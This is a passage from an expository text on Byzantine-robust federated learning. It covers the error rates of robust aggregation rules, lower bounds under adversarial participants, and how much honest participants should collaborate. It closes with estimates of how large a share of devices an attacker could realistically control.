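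| 2 | 53.0 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With unequal data and four attackers, setting f̂ one too low lowers accuracy by 43 percentage points, while setting it one too high lowers it by 5. If the number of attackers is uncertain, the server should therefore set f̂ high, but how high depends on the data. When the participants' data are similar, the maximum f̂ lowers accuracy by about two points whether or not anyone attacks, which is a small loss for the protection it gives. When the data are unequal and nobody attacks, the maximum f̂ lowers accuracy by 22 points, a third of the model's accuracy.

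With unequal data, accuracy at every f̂ from 4 to 7 is higher with four attackers than with none (54.6 against 48.5 at f̂ = 4), although the bound's worst-case coefficient is larger with attackers present. This is probably because the attack was crude. With f̂ = 4, the trimmed mean discards eight of the sixteen values in every coordinate. All eight come from honest participants when everybody is honest, but when attackers send large random numbers, some of the discarded values are theirs, so the rule keeps a larger share of the honest values. An attacker who stayed close to the honest values, like the hospital that sent 0.7, would not have this effect.

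## What pooling data gains when some participants are adversarial

A hospital may gain from training with others, even though training alone would avoid attacks and every robust rule leaves an error floor. One hospital has few images, and the error from having few can be much larger than the error attackers can add. The comparison is simplest when all honest participants draw their records from the same distribution, so that two honest hospitals differ only in which patients happened to come in. When the distributions differ, an error floor remains however much data the participants collect.

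The easiest learning task is to estimate the average of some measurement. Suppose each participant has m independent records, each with variance σ². The sum of these records has variance mσ², and dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², so their average has variance σ²/m and a typical error of σ/√m. If n honest participants pool their records, the error falls to σ/√(nm). With σ = 1, m = 100 and n = 1,000, the error falls from 0.1 to 0.0032, and a participant working alone would need 100,000 records to do as well.

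Training a model follows the same pattern, because a gradient is also an average over records. At the best model θ⋆, the expected gradient is zero, but the gradient on m records is typically about σ/√m from zero. If the loss on those records has curvature at least μ everywhere, the model that fits them best is within about σ/(μ√m) of θ⋆.

### Rates for the trimmed mean and the median

How much of this gain survives an attack? Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) answered this in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* for gradient descent with two of the rules from the previous section. With the trimmed mean, and after enough rounds, the distance from the trained model to θ⋆ is of order

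(f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm),

leaving out logarithms and the number of parameters. With the median it is of order

(f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm) + 1/m.

These rates hold for strongly convex population losses. The excess risk is then at most L/2 times the squared distance, so it shrinks faster than the distance. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the same expressions bound the excess risk itself. For other smooth losses, they bound the length of the gradient at the best model reached during training.

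The extra 1/m term comes from skewness. The median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, and an average over m records is still slightly skewed, by an amount that shrinks like 1/√m. Multiplying this skewness by the spread of the averages, also of order 1/√m, gives a gap between median and mean of order 1/m. The term does not increase the order of the error bound when each participant has at least as many records as there are participants.

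In exchange, the median needs weaker assumptions. It requires gradients on single records to have bounded variance and skewness, whereas the trimmed mean requires them to be sub-exponential, meaning large deviations are exponentially rare. The trimmed mean's adversarial term is (f̂/n)/√m, where f̂ is the number of attackers it guards against rather than the actual number, so choosing a larger f̂ to be safe weakens the guarantee.

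The table gives the leading terms when a tenth of the participants are adversarial.

| Participants (n) | Records each (m) | Alone: 1/√m | Adversarial term: (f/n)/√m | Sampling term: 1/√(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0032 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

In the first row, pooling reduces the error from 0.1 to about 0.013. The other two rows both have ten million records in total, but the error is about 0.0103 when the new records come from new participants and 0.0013 when the existing participants collect more. Adding participants while f/n stays fixed cannot reduce the error below 0.010. The adversarial term is always f/n times the error of learning alone, so when a tenth of the participants are attackers, pooling can reduce the error by at most roughly a factor of ten.

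All this assumes that the number of attackers grows in proportion to the group. If it stayed at 100, as in the first row, while the group grew to 100,000, the adversarial term would drop to 0.0001. The two terms are equal when f/n = 1/√n, which is about 32 attackers among 1,000 participants. With fewer attackers than that, the error still falls at the clean rate, up to a constant factor. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes a related effect, that dividing a fixed total of records among more participants can make robustness harder to achieve because each participant then holds fewer records.

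### Why records per participant matter

In the earlier example of estimating an average, 1,000 participants hold 100 records each. The honest participants' averages scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who reports a value 5 units away is easy to discard, but one whose report is 0.1 too high looks like an honest participant with a slightly unusual sample. If all 100 attackers do this, they move the overall average by a tenth of 0.1, which is the 0.010 in the table. If each participant holds 10,000 records instead, the honest averages scatter by only 0.01, and a report that is 0.1 too high is ten standard deviations out. The attackers then have to stay within about 0.01 of the true value, so they can move the average by only 0.001. Recruiting more honest participants does not narrow the scatter, so an attacker's report can be as far off as before without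 standing out.

A cleverer server cannot get around this. Suppose that the true value is either 0 or 0.028, that the honest averages are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, and that each participant is adversarial with probability 0.1. The two possible bell curves differ in about a ninth of their area. The attackers can fill in that difference by sending values from wherever the other curve is higher, so that the messages as a whole have the same distribution in both cases. Any estimate is then at least 0.014 off in one of the cases, and a million participants would not help. Yin and colleagues proved the general version for normally distributed data in d dimensions: every algorithm has a constant probability of an error of at least the order of

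(f/n)/√m + √(d/(nm)).

For a fixed number of parameters, the trimmed mean therefore has the best possible rate.

The limit also applies to distributions other than the normal. Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, study how well a learner can estimate a distribution from n batches of m records when f batches are corrupt. They measure the error by the largest difference between the probabilities that the estimate and the true distribution assign to the same event. Qiao and Valiant had already shown that this error can be at least (f/n)/(2√(2m)) for any number of batches. Jain and Orlitsky's method comes within a factor of order √(log(n/f)) of that limit for a wide range of distributions, including continuous ones.

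These rates look better than those from the previous section's theory. When the distributions are identical, the honest participants' gradients differ only by sampling noise, so G² is about σ²/m. With κ of order f/n, the floor κG² in the squared gradient corresponds to a gradient of length √(f/n)·σ/√m. In the example this is 0.032, about three times the 0.010 from Yin and colleagues.

The difference comes from the assumptions. If the only assumption is that the variance is at most 0.01, a tenth of honest participants can lie 0.32 from the centre, since a tenth of 0.32² is about 0.01. The server cannot safely discard such a group, and attackers who imitate it move the average by 0.032. If the honest averages are close to normal, fewer than 2 in 1,000 lie that far out, so a group of 100 there must consist mostly of attackers. Averages over many records usually are close to normal, so f/n is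 the more realistic rate when m is large. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) assume only bounded covariance in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* and prove that √(f/n) is then unavoidable.

Zhu and colleagues also explain why the results on momentum are consistent with the lower bounds above, which hold for every algorithm. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* gives an error that vanishes as training continues, but it assumes that the gradient noise is independent from round to round, which is true if participants keep receiving fresh records. A hospital with m fixed images can use momentum to average out the noise from small batches, but the average approaches the gradient on those m images, which still differs from the population gradient by about σ/√m.

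### Models with many parameters

The 0.010 in the table ignores the number of parameters d, and for the rules that Yin and colleagues analysed this is a serious omission. Their bound for the trimmed mean has an extra factor of d. Their theorem for the median requires, among other things, that

f/n + √(d·log(1 + nmc)/(n − f)) + 0.47·S/√m < 1/2,

where S bounds the skewness and c depends on the smoothness of the loss and the size of the parameter space. With n = 1,000, f = 100, m = 100 and c = 1, the first two terms alone limit d to about 12. The last term can be just as restrictive. Yin and colleagues prove that S is at most 480 in a simple linear regression, and with that value each participant would need more than 200,000 records. The true skewness may be far smaller, but a theorem with these conditions says little about neural networks.

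Part of the problem is the aggregation rules. Zhu and colleagues show that when only the covariance is bounded, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all have a worst-case error of at least the order of √(fd/(nm)). An honest vector misses the true gradient by about one standard deviation in each coordinate, in either direction. Attackers can send vectors that are one standard deviation too high in every coordinate. Each coordinate then looks normal, so a rule that examines one coordinate at a time has no basis for discarding it, and the small errors add up to a large one across d coordinates.

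The covariance matrix exposes this attack, because the attackers' vectors all point the same way and create an unusually large variance in that direction. Zhu and colleagues use a method called filtering. The server finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, lowers the weight of vectors that lie far out along it, and repeats this until the largest variance falls below a threshold. The principle is that of smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging, but the server avoids comparing every subset of participants. The best versions reach an error of order

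√(f/(nm)) + √(d/(nm))

up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound for bounded covariance.

For a model with 1,000 parameters and the usual n = 1,000, m = 100 and f = 100, a participant learning alone has an error of order √(d/m), or 3.2. Pooling reduces the sampling error to 0.1. The adversarial term is 1.0 for the coordinate-by-coordinate rules in the worst case and 0.032 for filtering. Attackers can therefore undo most of the gain from pooling under the coordinate-by-coordinate rules, but hardly any of it under filtering.

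The versions of filtering with the best rates are proved to work only while f/n stays below some unspecified constant. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether one rule can combine the optimal rate, fast computation and tolerance of nearly half the participants being adversarial. Computing the covariance of a whole network took too much computation, so in their experiments they split each layer into blocks of 1,000 parameters. With 20 attackers among 100 participants, filtering and a closely related method did well under every attack they tried on two datasets of small images, while each of the older rules failed under at least one. Averaging participants in random groups before filtering improves the proven rate, but it made the results worse in these tests.

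Sparsity is another way to reduce the dependence on d. Wang and colleagues study classification into K classes when at most q of the d inputs matter for each class. One participant, whose data the method trusts, fits a model with a penalty that pushes coefficients to zero, and uses a robust aggregate of everybody's gradients to correct for the smallness of its own sample. With the trimmed mean, the error is of order

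K^(5/2) · √(q·log(Kd)) · (1/√(nm) + (f/n)/√m),

so the number of inputs enters only through a logarithm. The theorem needs very large local samples, however: m must exceed n by a factor that includes K¹²q⁴. With three classes and five relevant inputs this factor is already over 300 million, before unspecified constants. The result is best read as evidence about the form of the rate, which agrees with that of Yin and colleagues.

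### Filtering whole datasets

These results all concern particular training algorithms and kinds of loss. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) take a more general approach in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. (PAC, or "probably approximately correct", means that with enough data the learner comes as close as desired to the best model, with as high a probability as desired.) Their learner receives the n datasets themselves, but an adversary may have replaced f < n/2 of them after seeing all the data. The learner works in three steps.

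1. For each pair of datasets, find the largest difference between their average losses over all models in the class. Konstantinov and colleagues call this the discrepancy.
2. Keep a dataset if its discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold.
3. Merge the datasets that remain and choose the model with the lowest average loss on them.

Write s(m) for the largest gap between empirical and population risk that uniform convergence allows, with high probability, on m honest records. The result is

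excess risk ≤ 2·s((n − f)m) + 6·(f/n)·s(m).

The proof starts with the honest datasets, each of which is within s(m) of the population risk. Any two of them therefore have a discrepancy of at most 2s(m), and with the threshold at that value the learner keeps them all, since they form a majority. A corrupt dataset can survive only if it is close to at least half of the others. Fewer than half of the others are corrupt, so it must be within 2s(m) of some honest dataset, and hence within 3s(m) of the population risk. Corrupt datasets make up at most a share f/n of what remains, so the average loss on the merged data is within s((n − f)m) + 3(f/n)s(m) of the population risk for every model. Minimising an objective that is off by at most ε gives an excess risk of at most 2ε, so the excess risk here is at most 2s((n − f)m) + 6(f/n)s(m).

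For many model classes s(m) is of order 1/√m, and the bound then has the same form as the rate for the trimmed mean. The bound requires neither convexity nor smoothness, and the learner does not need to know f. If no participant is adversarial, the second term disappears and the learner gets the full benefit of pooling. The bound assumes that the adversary controls a fixed set of participants. If the adversary can see all the data before choosing whom to corrupt, the proven rate has (f/n)^(1/4) in place of f/n, although Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this is an artefact of their proof.

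The learner's generality makes it hard to use. Finding the largest difference over all models can be intractable, and hospitals that are not allowed to share records cannot send in their datasets. The theorem mainly shows what is statistically possible.

### Why merging everything fails

The learner has to know which participant supplied each record. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that if the learner merges all the data first and then applies any single-dataset method, an adversary can keep the error above (f/n)/(8(1 − f/n)) with probability over 1/20, however large m is.

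Suppose 1,000 hospitals hold 100 images each, 100 of the hospitals are adversarial, and one in eighteen honest images is of a rare type. The 90,000 honest images then include about 5,000 of this type. The attackers control 10,000 images, so they can add another 5,000 of the same type with the opposite label. In the merged data the two labels are equally common, and no method can do better than guessing on these images. A learner that keeps the datasets separate can detect that about nine tenths of the hospitals with such images label them one way and only a tenth label them the other way.

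Keeping the datasets apart stops working when the images are so rare that most hospitals have none. Suppose one image in 2,000 is of this kind. The 900 honest hospitals then have about 45 in total, nearly all in different hospitals. Forty-five attackers can each submit a dataset that looks honest except for one such image with the wrong label, and the learner again has to guess. With 100,000 hospitals, about 4,500 honest datasets would contain such an image, but there would also be 10,000 attackers to imitate them. But with 10,000 images per hospital, almost every honest hospital would have a few, and the attackers would be outnumbered.

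Konstantinov and colleagues use this kind of example to prove a lower bound of (f/n)/(8m) on the error that an adversary can force with probability over 1/20. It holds for any number of participants and any class in which two models agree on one input and disagree on another. This lower bound falls like 1/m, whereas their upper bound typically falls like 1/√m, so a gap remains for general classes. For harder problems, such as estimating a normal mean, 1/√m is the correct rate.

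If an adversary can corrupt a share α of the records in a single dataset, no method can reliably get the error below 2α, even when a perfect model exists and the data are unlimited, as Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed in 2002. Jain and Orlitsky illustrate the problem with two coins. One always lands heads, and the other lands tails a tenth of the time. An adversary who controls a tenth of all the flips can make the first coin look like the second. But if the flips come in batches of 100 and the adversary controls a tenth of the batches, the honest nine-tenths still distinguish the coins, because the first coin produces no tails in any of them and the second produces about ten in each.

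### When pooling beats learning alone

By the same argument as above, a participant who trains alone has an excess risk of at most 2s(m). Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that honest participants benefit from sharing even if some others are malicious, but their constants show that this holds only for a small enough share. If s(m) is proportional to 1/√m, the pooled bound is smaller when

2/√(n − f) + 6f/n < 2,

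which for large groups means f/n below 1/3. The table gives the left-hand side for some cases, and learning alone scores 2.

| Participants (n) | Adversarial (f) | Pooled bound, in units of s(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 2.48 |

For the five hospitals with one attacker, the guarantee for pooling is slightly worse than for training alone. The threshold can also be lower than 1/3, because s(m) has to hold for all n participants at once. With 1,000 participants and 95% confidence, it could drop to about 0.18 for a very simple class of models, where the confidence requirement accounts for most of s(m). But these comparisons are between upper bounds, so a value above 2 means only that the theorem gives no reason to pool. The participants might still gain from pooling.

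Experiments suggest that pooling often helps more than the table indicates. Wang and colleagues tested their method on positions from the game Connect-4, with three possible outcomes to predict and 2 attackers among 10 participants. According to the table, pooling should barely help such a group. The starting model, fitted locally, was right 66.8% of the time. Pooling with a plain average reduced this to 26.8%, while the trimmed mean or the median raised it to 75.1%, slightly above the 74.5% of a model trained on all the data in one place. The experiment covered one dataset and one type of attack, and a stronger attack could have done more damage.

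Tests by Yin and colleagues on handwritten digits show how much accuracy a robust rule can recover, though they did not compare pooling with training alone. They split the images at random among 40 participants and had two of them replace every label y by 9 − y. With the plain average, this attack lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression model from 88.0% to 76.8%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The honest participants' data were alike, unlike in the cases where the plain average wins against swapped labels, so the robust rules had little honest variation to treat as an attack.

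## Choosing how much to collaborate

Training alone and pooling everything are the two ends of a scale, and a participant can also choose a point in between. The choice matters most when the honest participants' data differ. A hospital that treats mostly children can learn something from the X-rays of hospitals that treat mostly adults, but a model fitted to the group's average patient may not suit its own. In their study of personalised models, Allouah and colleagues let each honest participant i train its own model to minimise

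(1 − λ)·R̂ᵢ(θ) + λ·R̂(θ),

where R̂ᵢ is the average loss on its own m records and R̂ is the average over all honest participants. The collaboration level λ runs from 0 (learning alone) to 1 (full collaboration).

So far, the excess risk has concerned the average over all the honest participants' distributions, but participant i now wants a low Rᵢ(θ), the expected loss on a fresh record from its own distribution.

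### The best λ for estimating an average

Suppose again that the task is to estimate an average. Every honest participant has m independent records with variance σ², but the true means μᵢ now differ. Write μ̄ for the average of the honest participants' true means and σ_h² for their average squared distance from μ̄. Each participant computes the average yᵢ of its own records, and participant i then uses the estimate

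(1 − λ)·yᵢ + λ·F(y₁, …, yₙ),

where F is a robust aggregation rule with coefficient κ. The error of this estimate is the sum of three parts:

- sampling noise, with expected square (σ²/m)(1 − 2cλ + cλ²), where c = 1 − 1/(n − f)
- the mismatch between the group and participant i, which is λ(μ̄ − μᵢ)
- λ times the error of F, with expected square at most λ²κ(cσ²/m + σ_h²)

Raising λ from 0 to 1 cuts the squared noise from σ²/m to σ²/(m(n − f)), while the other two parts grow. The squared length of a sum of three vectors is at most three times the sum of their squared lengths, so the expected squared error is at most

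3·[(σ²/m)(1 − 2cλ + c(1 + κ)λ²) + λ²(‖μᵢ − μ̄‖² + κσ_h²)].

This is a quadratic in λ, and its derivative is zero at

λ = (cσ²/m) / (c(1 + κ)σ²/m + ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖² + κσ_h²).

For a typical participant ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖² is about σ_h², and c is close to 1 in a large group. The best λ is then roughly a product:

λ ≈ 1/(1 + κ) · (σ²/m)/(σ²/m + σ_h²).

The fraction (σ²/m)/(σ²/m + σ_h²) is the share of the variation between the participants' averages that comes from small samples rather than from real differences. If most of the variation is due to chance, the others' data are nearly as good as one's own. The factor 1/(1 + κ) lowers λ to account for adversarial participants. When κ is as low as possible, at f/(n − 2f), this factor equals (n − 2f)/(n − f). For five hospitals, one of them adversarial, it is 3/4, so λ should not exceed 0.75 even if all the hospitals had identical patient populations.

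The simulations by Allouah and colleagues use n = 600, m = 20, σ = 15 and σ_h = 2 as defaults. These values give σ²/m = 11.25, σ_h² = 4 and a fraction of 0.74. The table gives the best λ for the lowest possible κ, and the value of the term in square brackets in the bound at three levels of collaboration.

| Attackers (f) | κ | Best λ | Bracket at λ = 0 | Bracket at best λ | Bracket at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
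| 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 11.25 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 11.25 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 11.25 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

A quadratic is symmetric around its minimum, so full collaboration has a worse guarantee than learning alone whenever the best λ is below one half. In the example, with 150 attackers among 600 participants, the best λ is just below one half.

### Why the bound alone does not settle the matter

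The table leaves out the factor of 3. A participant who learns alone has an expected squared error of exactly 11.25, because the mismatch and the aggregation error are both zero at λ = 0. The bound at λ = 0 is three times as large, 33.75. With 100 attackers, the bound at the best λ is about 14, which is far below 33.75 but above 11.25. So the bound does not prove that collaboration gives a lower error than learning alone in this case. In a large group, it proves this only when the best λ is above 2/3.

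A more careful proof can avoid most of this loss. Sampling noise averages to zero, so it has no cross term with the fixed mismatch, and the proof can then add the aggregation error using the triangle inequality for root-mean-square errors. The guarantee becomes 8.6 for 100 attackers and 10.6 for 150, both better than 11.25. But these figures are for κ = f/(n − 2f), and none of the rules described earlier has a proven coefficient that low. The sharper proof shows a gain only when κ is below about 0.74, and the proven coefficient of the trimmed mean with 100 attackers is 1.9.

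The evidence for a gain therefore has to come from simulation. Allouah and colleagues drew the honest participants' true means from a normal distribution centred on 10, and the adversarial participants flipped the sign of what they sent. If the true means were centred on 0, flipping signs would do little harm. They aggregated using nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, and averaged each result over 20 runs.

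With 150 attackers, the right λ halved the error compared with learning alone. The bracket in the bound gives almost the same figure, 49%, so the factor of 3 seems to be an artefact of the proof, at least for this attack. The λ with the lowest measured error also followed the formula's trend as the settings changed. With 100 attackers, the formula's best λ falls from 0.80 to 0.33 as σ_h rises from 0 to 4. It rises from 0.01 to 0.74 as σ rises from 1 to 31, because a participant with noisier records has more to gain from others. The best λ in the simulation also stayed below 1, even at the largest σ.

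However, the simulation included only one attack, while the formula is meant to cover the worst one. A stronger attack could reduce or remove the gain.

### The bound for classifiers

To train a classifier, participant i runs its own version of distributed gradient descent. In each round it sends its current model to the others, who send back the gradients of their losses at that model. Participant i combines these gradients with a robust rule, adds (1 − λ) times its own gradient to λ times the combined one, and moves its model in the direction opposite to this sum. If the step takes the model outside a permitted set, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest point inside.

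Allouah and colleagues assume that each honest participant's loss is L-smooth and strongly convex with curvature at least μ, and that the loss on any record lies between 0 and 1. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the honest participants' samples, the excess risk of participant i is at most

(1 − μ/(2L))ᵀ·(L/μ)·Δ + 5Lλ²κG²/μ² + 2λΦ + 4β·√((1 − λ + λ/(n − f))²/m + λ²/(m(n − f))).

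The proof starts from the risk on participant i's own distribution and switches to the blended population risk, then to the blended empirical risk, where the optimisation error applies. It then makes the same switches in reverse for the best possible model. Each switch adds to the bound.

The term with Δ is the initial error that remains after T rounds, where Δ is the starting model's blended loss minus the minimum blended loss. This term shrinks geometrically, by 5% per round if L/μ is 10.

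The κG² term is the adversarial floor. Participant i multiplies the aggregated gradient by λ, which multiplies the gradient's squared error by λ², so halving λ reduces the floor by three quarters.

The term 2λΦ measures how badly the group's data fit participant i. Φ is any upper bound on |Rᵢ(θ) − R(θ)| that holds for every model θ, where R is the average population risk of the honest participants. Putting weight λ on the group's loss can shift the estimate of participant i's risk by up to λΦ. The factor of 2 appears because this error can occur for both the trained model and the best one. Collecting more records does not reduce this term.

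The last term comes from finite samples. β grows with the richness of the class of models and is

β = √(p·log(em/p)) + √(log(1/δ)),

where p is the pseudo-dimension, the measure of richness mentioned earlier, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The square root in the bound depends on how the blended loss spreads its weight over records. In a large group it is close to (1 − λ)/√m until λ approaches 1, as if participant i had m/(1 − λ)² records of its own. Giving the group half the weight is thus worth about four times the data, as far as this term is concerned.

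### When the best λ is zero

If we let T go to infinity, assume a large group, and leave out terms that vanish as the group grows, the bound becomes

aλ² + 2λΦ + 4(1 − λ)β/√m, with a = 5LκG²/μ².

The derivative is 2aλ + 2Φ − 4β/√m, which is zero at

λ ≈ (2β/√m − Φ)/a.

A result above 1 means full collaboration and a result below 0 means none. So the best λ is 0 whenever Φ is at least 2β/√m, which means the others' data would cause participant i more error than its own small sample does. This condition does not depend on the number of attackers, because λ² is much smaller than λ when λ is small, so a participant who collaborates only slightly takes on a tiny part of the adversarial floor. The attackers affect only how large λ should be once collaboration is worthwhile.

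Suppose 1,000 participants have 10,000 records each, 100 of them are adversarial, and the pseudo-dimension is 10. At 95% confidence, β is about 10.6, so 2β/√m is 0.21. Take L = 1, μ = 0.5, G² = 0.1 and κ = 0.125, so a = 0.25. If Φ is 0.1, the best λ is about 0.45. The bound is then 0.37, compared with 0.42 for learning alone and 0.46 for full collaboration. With 200 attackers, κ rises to 1/3 and the best λ drops to 0.17. If Φ were 0.25, participant i should learn alone however few attackers there were.

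Without attackers, a is zero and the simplified bound is linear in λ, so the best λ is at one of the two extremes. *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) compares these extremes for smooth, strongly convex losses without adversaries. In estimating an average, by contrast, an intermediate λ was best even without attackers, because the mismatch term was squared and was negligible for small λ.

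Allouah and colleagues simplify further and give the best λ as roughly

(√(p/m) − Φ) / ((f/n)·G²),

again cut off at 0 and 1. This shows which quantities push λ up or down, but nobody should put numbers into it. It omits L/μ², which is needed to turn a squared gradient into a difference in loss.

Even the version with all its constants is unreliable for choosing λ. The earlier analysis of gradient descent, applied to the blended loss, gives a floor of λ²κG²/(2μ), provided that training stays inside the permitted set. This floor is smaller than the theorem's by a factor of 10L/μ, which is 20 in the example. With the smaller floor, a is 0.0125 and the best λ is 1 instead of 0.45. The qualitative advice still holds, but the recommendation of partial collaboration in this example came from a loose constant.

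The sampling term is also very large for realistic sample sizes. For a hospital with 1,000 images and a class of models with pseudo-dimension 10, the bound for learning alone is 1.17, although no loss can exceed 1.

### Experiments on phishing and handwritten digits

The theorem cannot give reliable values of λ, so the experiments matter more than usual. Allouah and colleagues trained classifiers with 20 participants, of whom up to 9 were adversarial and sent gradients with the sign reversed. The defence was again nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. They used logistic regression to recognise phishing websites and a convolutional network to classify MNIST digits.

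Allouah and colleagues gave each participant 16, 48 or 128 records in the phishing task and 32 or 64 images in the MNIST task. To control how much the participants differed, they drew each one's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. A small α gives very uneven mixes, and α = ∞ gives every participant the same mix. They used α = 3 for phishing, and both 0.5 and ∞ for MNIST. Each participant's test data had the same mix as its training data. The results are averages over five runs.

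With 9 attackers, accuracy under full collaboration fell below 50%, about what random guessing would achieve in the two-class phishing task. This is expected because 9 attackers among 20 participants is close to the limit of one half. The lowest possible κ is then 4.5, compared with 0.75 for 6 attackers and 0.21 for 3. Reducing λ recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Partial collaboration worked best in the intermediate cases. On MNIST, with 3 or 6 attackers and few images per participant, some λ between 0 and 1 gave higher accuracy than either extreme. The same happened in the phishing task with 3 attackers, and in a larger test where 200 participants with 32 images each classified digits as below 5 or not.

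In the phishing task, the more data each participant had, the smaller the share of attackers needed for learning alone to outperform full collaboration. The theory predicts this, because 2β/√m shrinks as m grows while the mismatch does not.

Allouah and colleagues define fine-tuned collaboration as the λ that performs best in retrospect, so their experiments show the best result that tuning can achieve. A real participant has to choose λ before seeing the test results and will usually do somewhat worse. Attackers also made up 15% to 45% of the group in these experiments, and partial collaboration would help less if their share were smaller.

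### How far the assumptions hold

Strong convexity is the most restrictive assumption. Logistic regression satisfies it on a bounded set of models if the data vary in every direction or the loss includes a suitable penalty, but the curvature μ can be very small. Since a is proportional to 1/μ², the best λ under the theorem then allows almost no collaboration. In the example above, reducing μ from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers the best λ from 0.45 to 0.0002. The theorem does not cover the MNIST network, because neural networks are not convex, although the same pattern appeared in the experiments with that network.

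The loss must also stay between 0 and 1 and curve upwards everywhere, so no two permitted models can be more than √(8/μ) apart. Participants can rescale an ordinary loss to meet this condition, but they must first know roughly where the good models are. However, the bounded set keeps the heterogeneity bound G finite, even in the earlier example of fitting a straight line.

The formula for λ depends on Φ, which no participant knows. For classification, Allouah and colleagues suggest a distance between distributions that compares only the inputs. This works only when everybody labels in the same way, because two hospitals with identical X-rays but opposite labels would have a distance of zero. Their more general definition avoids this problem by comparing losses.

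Estimating Φ from data is difficult in either case. The decision to collaborate at all depends on whether Φ exceeds 2β/√m, but with m records of its own, participant i can measure its risk only to within an error of order β/√m. The data are therefore least informative when Φ is close to this threshold. Attackers can also distort any estimate that uses what they send.

The algorithm also needs more computation, because every participant trains a different model. Each round requires up to n² gradients instead of n, which means up to 400 instead of 20 in the experiments, and up to a million instead of a thousand for a group of 1,000. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is inefficient and present it as a way to study what is possible in principle.

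### Setting λ in practice

A participant can avoid estimating Φ, G and μ by holding back some of its own records and choosing the λ that performs best on them. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) does this in a setting without adversaries, using 80% of the records for training and 20% for validation. It mixes the finished local model with the finished common model, whereas Allouah and colleagues mix the losses during training. Mixing finished models requires much less training, because the group trains one common model and each participant can try every λ afterwards.

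This kind of test suits the adversarial setting because it uses only the participant's own records, so other participants cannot corrupt it. If λ = 0 is among the candidates, the local model will score better than a common model that attackers have ruined. However, the participant should keep the model it tested. If it chose λ in a trial run and then trained again, attackers could behave well in the trial and attack afterwards.

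The weakness of using held-out data to choose how much to collaborate is that the accuracy estimates are noisy. A hospital with 1,000 images would hold back 200, and an accuracy of about 80% measured on 200 images has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points. A participant with 16 records would hold back three, too few to guide the choice. Participants with little data, who have the most to gain from collaboration, are therefore the least able to tune it.

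λ does not need to be exact. In the estimation example with 100 attackers, an error of 0.1 in λ raises the bracketed term from 4.6 to 4.8, and an error of 0.3 raises it to 6.3. Trying four or five values is probably enough.

Learning alone should always be one of the options. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) reports that most personalised methods failed to beat local training when the participants' data differed strongly, and proposes letting participants adapt how much they rely on each partner. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), Toso, Anderson and colleagues keep part of each model private and share only a learned representation.

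Validation also does not replace a robust aggregation rule. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that personalisation can do little with a badly corrupted common model, so the protection it offers depends on the aggregation rule. A participant who tunes λ without a robust rule may end up learning alone when it could have gained from the others.

### What share of participants an attacker could control

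The best λ depends on f/n, the fraction of participants who are adversarial. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier work on attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy typically assumed fractions of 20% to 50%. They argue that these are unrealistically high for training across phones, where an attacker might corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of devices and control the updates from at most 0.01%.

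Their argument is mainly about cost. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so a quarter of them would be 250 million phones, which would cost more than $6 billion at roughly $25 each. An attacker could instead rent or build a network of hijacked phones, but would have to keep it hidden from anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. The attacker could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. Somebody inside the company could perhaps control a double-digit percentage of the installations, but would probably control the server as well, and no aggregation rule can guard against a malicious server.

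The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from measured attacks. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they know such systems unusually well but also have an interest in the conclusion. By the same arithmetic, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, which a government or a large competitor could afford.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested how much damage these shares can do when the server uses a plain average. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters grouped by writer, and Purchase contains shopping records. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

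| Dataset | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of devices | Corrupted updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. This seems fair for corrupted data, but the last column shows losses of 9 or 10 points on two of the three datasets. Elsewhere in the paper they argue that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter commercially and could go unnoticed, because the company would not know what accuracy it should have reached. With robust rules, however, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of devices were adversarial, and limiting the length of each update worked as well as more elaborate defences.

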